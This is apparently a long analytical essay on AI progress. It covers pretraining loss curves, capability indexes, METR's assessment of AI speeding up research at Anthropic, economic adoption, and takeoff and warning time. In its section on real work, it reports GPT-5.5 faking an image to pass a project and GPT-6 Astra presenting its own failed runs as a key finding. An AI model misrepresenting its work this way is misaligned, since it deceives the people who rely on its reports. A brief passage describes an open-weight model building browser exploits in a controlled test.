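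According to Techkoll, METR reads the figures Kaplan published on 4 December as showing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. But if the whole field had discovered a better way to pretrain models in early 2026, both curves should have bent sharply. The sharper bend at OpenAI is some evidence of a cause in that company's own history.

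### Two years of improvements in one model

The dates fit gw's suggestion that OpenAI released two years of saved-up improvements once it could scale up pretraining again. The bend falls close to March 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its problems and scale up again, perhaps more than once.

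If gw is right, the sharpest bend in the record came from steady refinement whose results showed up late. Anthropic had no such stall, and its curve is smoother, as we would expect under this explanation.

At the fitted rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, a period that covers both the stall and the catching up. That is an average of about 0.06 a year. If this explanation is right and the backlog is now used up, loss should keep falling at roughly that pace, well below 0.156 a year but well above 0.022.

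Whether larger training runs alone could have lowered loss by 0.156 depends on how far the models started from the floor, the lowest loss they could reach. Hoffmann's scaling law, with its combined exponent of 0.154, gives a rough estimate of the computing needed. A model that starts 0.5 above the floor would need about 11 times as much, and one that starts 0.25 above it would need nearly 600 times as much. A company that had put off scaling for two years could believably manage an elevenfold increase, but not a 600-fold one. Outsiders don't know how far OpenAI's models are from the floor on this particular sample, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better methods, though gw's account requires both.

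### What loss leaves out

Three OpenAI models show that a company can raise capability in two quite different ways. Lorica gives the index scores for GPT-4o and o3, and the score for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than both | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 the older way, by training a bigger model that predicted text better, and it scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 gained 22 points, largely through reinforcement learning. At the pace of the older, non-reasoning models, those gains would have taken about 1.6 and 3.4 years.

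This is fairly strong evidence that a new method drove OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Its mainstream models' loss barely changed while their scores rose quickly, so better pretraining cannot have been the main reason. The comparison makes o3 look somewhat better than it is, because part of its advantage comes from thinking for longer.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much each of the two routes contributed to progress among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He tracked ECI scores over time among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, meaning that they predicted text equally well. These scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So if the best open-weight score rises by 10 points in a year, models whose base models predict text no better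 than last year's gain about 5. The results were similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture.

A roughly even split counters the idea that pretraining no longer matters. Ivanov is unsure whether the split applies to the leading closed models. Makers of open-weight models can train on stronger models' answers, which may raise scores without improving the base model's predictions.

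### Why the indexes did not bend in 2026

OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 did not produce a second bend in the capability indexes, although they should have if lower loss makes models more capable. The ECI shows no break at that point, and neither does METR's own index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used to survey recent models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

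Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that uses extra tokens well can score much higher than another that predicts text equally well. Both indexes let models write at length, so their scores reflect both abilities. According to METR, the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

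Suppose a company's models gain 14 index points every year. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. In 2026, 4 come from better use of tokens and 10 from better prediction. The index rises in a straight line, even though better prediction contributes five times as many points in 2026 as in 2025.

The proposal is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. That would be an odd coincidence unless something linked them. A fixed budget could, because researchers and chips that a company moves to pretraining are not available for reinforcement learning. The proposal is also fairly easy to check with tests that allow only a short answer and no reasoning beforehand. If it is right, OpenAI's models should have improved much faster on these tests since February 2026 than before. If they haven't,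 the more likely explanation is that the loss figures exaggerate the change, perhaps because they come from a small sample of code.

### One company at a time

The industry-wide index records only the best model from any company, so it also hides differences between companies. The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the scores by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not rise that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated, so it was also slightly faster after both had, and it caught up and took the lead.

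So the record never sped up twice. A hypothetical example shows why, with two companies that both start at a score of 130. Company A doubles its pace from 6 to 12 points a year at once, while Company B improves by 7 points in the first year and then by 14 a year. B catches up with A after three and a half years. Until then the record rises by 12 points a year, and afterwards by 14. Anyone watching only the record would barely notice that B's pace had doubled.

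nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic's break was the same event as OpenAI's, namely reasoning training on a large scale, arriving about a year later. People attribute the later break to coding agents that help with AI research. Nobody gave that explanation for the earlier one, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. One method with two starting dates would explain both.

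The weak point in nostalgebraist's explanation is the timing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, well before the company's pace of progress changed. The explanation therefore depends on the word "large-scale", because Anthropic would have to have had the method for months before putting serious computing into it. That is quite possible, but outsiders have only a few scores to judge by. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how much computing it used for reinforcement learning in each model.

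### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to much better evidence. Between August and October 2026, a small team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure it could publish was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

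Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a team's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled from 10 points a year to 20, AI would be responsible for 8 of the extra 10 points, and the pace without it would be 12. The team thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

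The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. Anthropic's training runs were growing, but no faster than before.

The estimate of the speed-up is less certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. We would expect that drop from nostalgebraist's account, because OpenAI had already sped up during the baseline period. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

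Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to combine them. METR's conclusion deserves weight because it comes from experienced outsiders who saw the data, but it is still a judgement, and the 80% in particular has little public support.

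Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

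### A jump or a steeper slope?

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models. Todd estimated from Anthropic's index, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, which would be six months of progress in two months. A single unusually large model can produce a jump like this without any change in the pace of research. The company gets next year's capability early, then has to wait for its budget to grow.

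dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another forum writer, had an AI model redraw METR's published points to see how well this idea fits. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the points quite well. If AI assistance needs about ten weeks to show up in later models, the slope after that delay is 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay's guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. The error bars are wide enough that the true scores might even lie on one straight line.

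METR's finding about training compute makes a jump harder to explain. If Mythos Preview used no more compute than the trend predicted, either its lead must have come from better methods or the models released around it must have been small for their dates. dprkay suspects that Claude Opus 4.7 was one of these small models. Either way, some of the doubling that METR measured may come from one very good model in a short series of data points.

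### How much of the work did AI do?

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers' work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by 10 points a year, with 5 points from growing training compute and 5 from better methods. If the total doubles to 20 while compute still supplies 5, methods must supply 15, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the original total, they would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

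Better methods in turn need both researchers to think of them and computing power to test them. A simple formula that gives the two inputs equal importance is

pace of better methods = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

If the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adjusts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at roughly tenfold. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelvefold.

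The agreement between the two figures, ten and twelve, is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and people who feel much faster at their work may be spending the time on tasks that matter less. Doubt that Anthropic's researchers get ten days' work done in a day is also a reason to doubt either the doubling or AI's share of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that growth in the computing used for experiments could explain part of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing used to train models. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments to match. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. When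 both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. If the two together produced the 80% that METR attributes to AI, AI's direct share would be 44%.

This also makes METR's result easier to believe. If computing for experiments grew in proportion to labour, tripling the pace of finding better methods would take three times the labour instead of nine. However, the argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, and the public record doesn't show how fast its computing for experiments grew. One could also fairly reply that AI deserves credit for computing that the company bought only because AI had made it worth buying. Separating the effect of better models from that of more computing still matters for forecasting the next year, because a company can give every researcher a better model in a day but has to wait for more chips.

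Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay notes that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a different explanation, which Anthropic redacted except to say that it wasn't AI. But a workforce growing at a constant rate was already part of the old trend, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if hiring itself had sped up.

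Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if progress really did double, then either AI added a great deal of research labour, or a given amount of research now produces more than it used to, or inputs such as hiring and experimental computing accelerated. Anyone who doubts AI's role must therefore accept one of the other two explanations. More productive research probably explains some of the late 2025 speed-up, since METR thinks causes other than AI contributed then. Davidson also sees evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing speeds up as well. That conclusion holds only if experimental computing did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes.

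AI assistance probably made a real contribution to the faster progress at Anthropic in 2026, and a share of around half seems as defensible as METR's 80%. It is a poor explanation for what happened in 2024, and OpenAI's loss curve can be explained without it.

### What another year of data could show

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
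|---|---|
| A new method (reasoning training) | Index scores keep their post-2024 pace, then slow unless another method arrives |
| Saved-up improvements | OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.06 a year instead of 0.156 |
| Reasoning training reaching companies at different times | Anthropic keeps its new pace but does not speed up again, while any company that adopts the method late speeds up once |
| More computing | Gains follow budgets, and models trained with equal computing improve no faster than before |
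| AI speeding up research | Models trained with equal computing improve faster than before, at several companies |

Growth in reasoning training could slow first. When reinforcement learning used a small part of a company's training compute, the company could easily increase it tenfold. dprkay thinks that its share is now very high and may be impossible to double again. Once the share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. If index scores rise more slowly in 2027 without a slowdown in spending, that would suggest that much of the recent pace came from this one-off expansion.

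The loss series will be easier to interpret than the indexes if OpenAI keeps publishing it, but it may not show what caused the faster progress of 2026. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Even if loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, gw could still be right about the backlog, because AI could have taken over as the cause just as the backlog ran out.

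A straight line on the indexes also wouldn't settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. That feedback loop ought to bend the line upwards, but by Cotra's reasoning, ideas become harder to find at a faster rate when research speeds up, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. And dprkay points out that the index may tend towards straight lines anyway, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

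A better test would compare models trained with the same amount of computing at different dates, which only the developers can do properly. If AI is improving the research, each year's efficiency gain should be larger than the last, even when the amount of training computing stays fixed. To distinguish AI's help from Tadepalli's explanation, the developer would also have to disclose how much computing it used for experiments each year. METR's team may have seen some of these figures at Anthropic, but the public has not.

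## How fast AI spreads between labs and through the economy

In theories of innovation waves, a long period of copying and adoption follows a breakthrough. Copying determines how many groups can build a powerful system, and with AI it has been very fast. Rival developers matched the first reasoning models within months. Adoption, which determines how soon everyone else's work changes, has been much slower, and most firms report that AI has not yet changed their productivity.

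### Copying between developers

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it did not publish its training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitors knew little except that the approach worked, but they caught up quickly.

| Date | Reasoning model | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 2 |
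| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with open weights | 4 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its R1 model scored 79.8% on an American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, released less than seven weeks earlier. DeepSeek also published its training method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so other labs didn't have to rediscover it.

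The lag looks longer when counted from the invention instead of the product. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek-R1. Getting the most out of a method can take even longer, as it did at Anthropic if nostalgebraist is right about the company's faster progress in late 2025.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Epoch AI once put the average lag on its capabilities index at three months, and now puts it at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis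 finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch's figures show little sign that the gap is closing, despite Semafor's headline.

The leading closed developers are even closer together. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic moved ahead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

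A lag of half a year gives defenders little time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can download it and doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for a regulator.

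### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share at about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose at once to about 18%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0%.

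So adoption grew by about 3 percentage points a year under the old question and has grown by about 7 under the new one. At 7 points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by the middle of 2030. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the questions differ. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October because of an executive order, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Nobody yet knows how much that affects the answers.

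Firms now adopt AI somewhat faster than they expect to. In early 2025, about 9% expected to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that forecast. The latest usage rate is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to be using AI six months from now.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count different things. The Census figure counts a shop with two employees the same as a company with ten thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses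 paid for an AI product in September, but its data appear to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who are unlikely to be typical.

Workers often start using AI before their employers have a plan for it. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

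### Electricity, computers and the internet

Historical comparisons of adoption are fair only if they measure the same kind of use at the same length of time after each technology's launch. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes such a comparison, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a later result from the same survey, for use at work in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. An official survey in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, included a similar question about computers.

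| Measure | Technology | Years since launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults who use it at all | Generative AI | 2 | About 40% |
| | Internet | 2 | About 20% |
| | Personal computer | 3 | About 20% |
| People who use it for work | Generative AI | 3 | About 41% |
| | Computers | 3 | About 25% |

By these measures, people have taken up AI faster than computers or the internet, partly because they already own the equipment. An office in 1984 had to buy a computer for several thousand dollars, while a worker today can open a chatbot in a browser. Falling prices have also helped. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

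Comparing the spread of AI with that of electricity requires measuring how much work the technology does, because a count of users would include a factory with one electric lamp. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. They supplied over half by about 1920.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparable figure for AI in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Hours of use don't measure the share of work AI does, and executives aren't typical workers. But the figure suggests that AI is at about the same early stage as factory electricity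 was in 1899, and that it got there in a fraction of the time.

### Using a tool and reorganising around it

A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email has adopted AI, but the firm works as it did before. Factories made large gains from electricity only when they changed their layouts. The profit and productivity figures for AI suggest that few firms have reorganized their work around it in a similar way.

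McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported an effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a per cent a year. When the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

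Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that reports every five years, concluded in November 2026 that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes exceptions in a few AI-heavy American industries, where output per worker is climbing quickly while payrolls shrink.

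For now, the clearest economic effect of AI is the cost of building it. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. The productivity J-curve predicts heavy spending before any visible gain, but a bad investment would look the same at this stage.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that this slowness will last comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI changes the world through separate stages, each with its own pace, and that people who forecast from benchmarks usually look only at the first. They do not expect AI's effects to be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

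| Stage | What happens | Example from Narayanan's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | People and institutions change how they work | Extreme personalisation |

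Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because people can't tell from a test of a model whether a product built on it is useful. A hospital might need software that works with its records, evidence that the software is safe, and rules about who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't provide any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

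The main reply is that the delays with earlier technologies came from having to reorganise people's work around a machine, and an AI that could do a whole job would require much less of that. Firms already know how to give a new employee an account, a manager and a list of tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), calling such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He thought it might arrive while firms were still struggling to fit weaker AI into their work, in which case the economic effect could be a jump.

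Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's impacts are gradual at first but does not accept that this makes AI like past technologies, because early effects can be gradual whatever comes later. But its author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

The adoption figures so far support Narayanan and Kapoor, but they don't test Aschenbrenner's argument, because until recently no AI could do a whole job. Even an AI that could do one would not remove every delay. A licensed engineer must still sign off a bridge design, and much work requires someone to be physically present. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for work that firms already send to strangers over the internet.

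### Whole projects instead of test questions

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with the one a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

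The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The last gain fits a steady climb up an S-curve, though it looks like a leap. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about sevenfold between October and June and nearly fourfold between June and November, or roughly 30% a month in both periods. If that continued, the score would pass 90% in the late summer of 2027. However, three data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the testers also improved the agents' tools along the way and gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 a project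 instead of the usual $50.

The index also casts doubt on time horizons as a general measure. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the AI agents. In minutes, agents finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon can't summarise results like these because it relies on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI.

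Automatic grading can make AI look more useful than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave the newer GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, although human judges had given the model 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed that it was crude. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automatic grading is better for tracking progress than for deciding whether to hand a job to AI.

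In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing a graphic and planning research, and judged whether Epoch would accept the results from an employee. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

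In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Neither model reached the employee standard on any task, so Epoch could not hand over any jobs to either one, although correcting Fable 5.2's work presumably took less time.

Once AI can do a task well enough, adoption can be quick. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Epoch didn't need to redesign the organisation to do this, which slightly supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

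### Work inside the AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents do far worse inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. These companies have the best models, expert staff and strong incentives to use them, which suggests that a lack of skills and suitable products may not fully explain slow adoption elsewhere.

Naam compared two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. One came from converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizon, and the other from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply task lengths of about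 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The larger ratios overstate the gap because they compare the best model from any company with the work of OpenAI's and Google's own models. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and that includes the 26.7-hour figure. Human times differ between the two settings too, because METR times people who are new to a task, and they take longer than an employee who knows the project.

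With an 80% threshold, a modest number of bad requests can also produce an enormous gap. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon and its success follows METR's usual curve. If the agent can't do 15% of the tasks people give it, however short they are, perhaps because the requests are too vague, its 80% horizon falls fivefold. At 19%, the horizon falls more than thirtyfold, and at 20% it disappears. Naam's ratio of 33 could therefore come largely from nearly a fifth of requests being impossible for the agent. Naam discusses impossible tasks in a reply to critics, and vague requests are part of real work anyway.

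OpenAI's own account supports a weaker version of Naam's claim. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a 12-minute limit on what agents can do. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents can do long tasks with help, but researchers can't yet rely on them to work unsupervised. OpenAI called its November update "jagged frontier" research for much the same reason.

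Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If horizons multiply by six every year, a constant 33-fold gap delays each milestone by about two years, while a widening gap could delay it indefinitely. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improved.

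### Does AI look like earlier general-purpose technologies?

So far, the spread of AI through the economy fits the theory of slow diffusion. People have tried AI sooner than they tried computers, but they use it lightly, few firms report higher profits, and productivity statistics have barely moved. Copying between developers doesn't fit the theory, but it concerns the supply of AI rather than its use.

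The share of firms using AI will be a poor guide to whether this changes, because it can rise to 90% without any firm reorganising its work. Daily use at work, now 16%, and hours of use are better guides, as is McKinsey's 37% figure, which would have to start rising. The strongest evidence would be large productivity gains within a year of adoption at firms that had not redesigned their work, since electricity and computers brought few such gains. If AI can take over whole jobs, the gains should appear first in remote freelance work, where clients could switch to an AI agent without changing anything else. A score of 90% on the Remote Labor Index with no fall in freelancers' pay or bookings would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

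## Takeoff speed and warning time under each view

Slow adoption gives firms, schools and workers years to adjust to AI, but some dangers don't depend on adoption. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous as soon as one hostile group can run it, even if few other organizations use AI. Takeoff speed and warning time both matter for such dangers. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from moderately powerful to far beyond human ability, or how quickly it transforms the economy. Warning time is the time between clear signs that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival.

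### A slow takeoff can still be quick

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined takeoff by world output, the total value of what people produce in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without such a four-year doubling before it.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years would require 19% growth a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. In Christiano's slow case, people would therefore live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme change. In a fast takeoff of the kind Byrnes expects, the economy could look fairly ordinary until one team's new system overtook everything else.

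However, output is a late indicator. If firms take years to reorganise around AI, a dangerous model could exist while economic growth is still 3%. The definition is more useful for describing a takeoff afterwards than for detecting one as it begins.

Continuous progress can be fast, though people often assume it must be slow. For example, world output could double in four years, and each later doubling could take 20% less time than the last, without any sudden jump.

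| Doubling | Time it takes (years) | Year in which it ends | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4 times |
| 4th | 2.0 | 11.8 | 16 times |
| 8th | 0.8 | 16.6 | 256 times |
| 12th | 0.3 | 18.6 | 4,096 times |

Suppose output first doubles in four years, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Output never jumps, and the path counts as slow under Christiano's definition. Yet the doubling times add up to 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 years, so output would mathematically become infinite in year 20. Physical limits would intervene first, but the early years give little sign of how soon. A forecaster who extended the growth rate of the first four years would expect output to be about 18 times its starting level after 16.6 years, but it would be 256 times. To get useful warning from a smooth curve, forecasters have to estimate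 how the growth rate is changing.

### What each view predicts

If AI is an economic wave, people should have years of warning before it affects jobs, prices and output, but they get almost no warning before a model can design a virus.

If AI advances by rare breakthroughs, the most dangerous systems would come from a new method, and test scores from older systems would be of little use in predicting what they could do. The warning time could be as short as the gap between a method's first success and its first large training run.

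If AI capability improves through steady refinement, past trends can help forecast it, unless each year's progress in AI research speeds up the next year's. In that case, a straight-line forecast will underestimate future progress.

| View | Expected takeoff and notice | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic waves | Social effects build over decades, with long notice. No prediction about capability | Large productivity gains within a year at many firms that have not reorganised |
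| Rare breakthroughs | Capability may stall and then leap, with little notice | Published forecasts of scores stay accurate through the next change of method |
| Steady refinement | Abilities arrive near the dates that trends suggest | One release lands two or more years above a forecast made six months earlier |
| Steady refinement with feedback | Forecasts work at first, then progress outruns them and notice shrinks | AI does most AI research, but yearly efficiency gains at a fixed amount of training computing don't grow |

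Reasoning models show how hard it is to apply these tests fairly. Their initial jump was too small to count against steady refinement, but the faster pace that followed made long-range forecasts wrong. A supporter of steady refinement can say that forecasters had time to correct their forecasts, but that defence is reasonable only for people who could have acted within months.

### Counting the months

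A simple calculation shows how pace and jumps affect warning time. Suppose a warning sign appears 20 points before a dangerous ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For cyberattacks, the sign might be an agent that completes half the steps of a realistic break-in. Then

notice in months = 12 × (20 − size of any jump) ÷ points gained per year − delay before outsiders see the model

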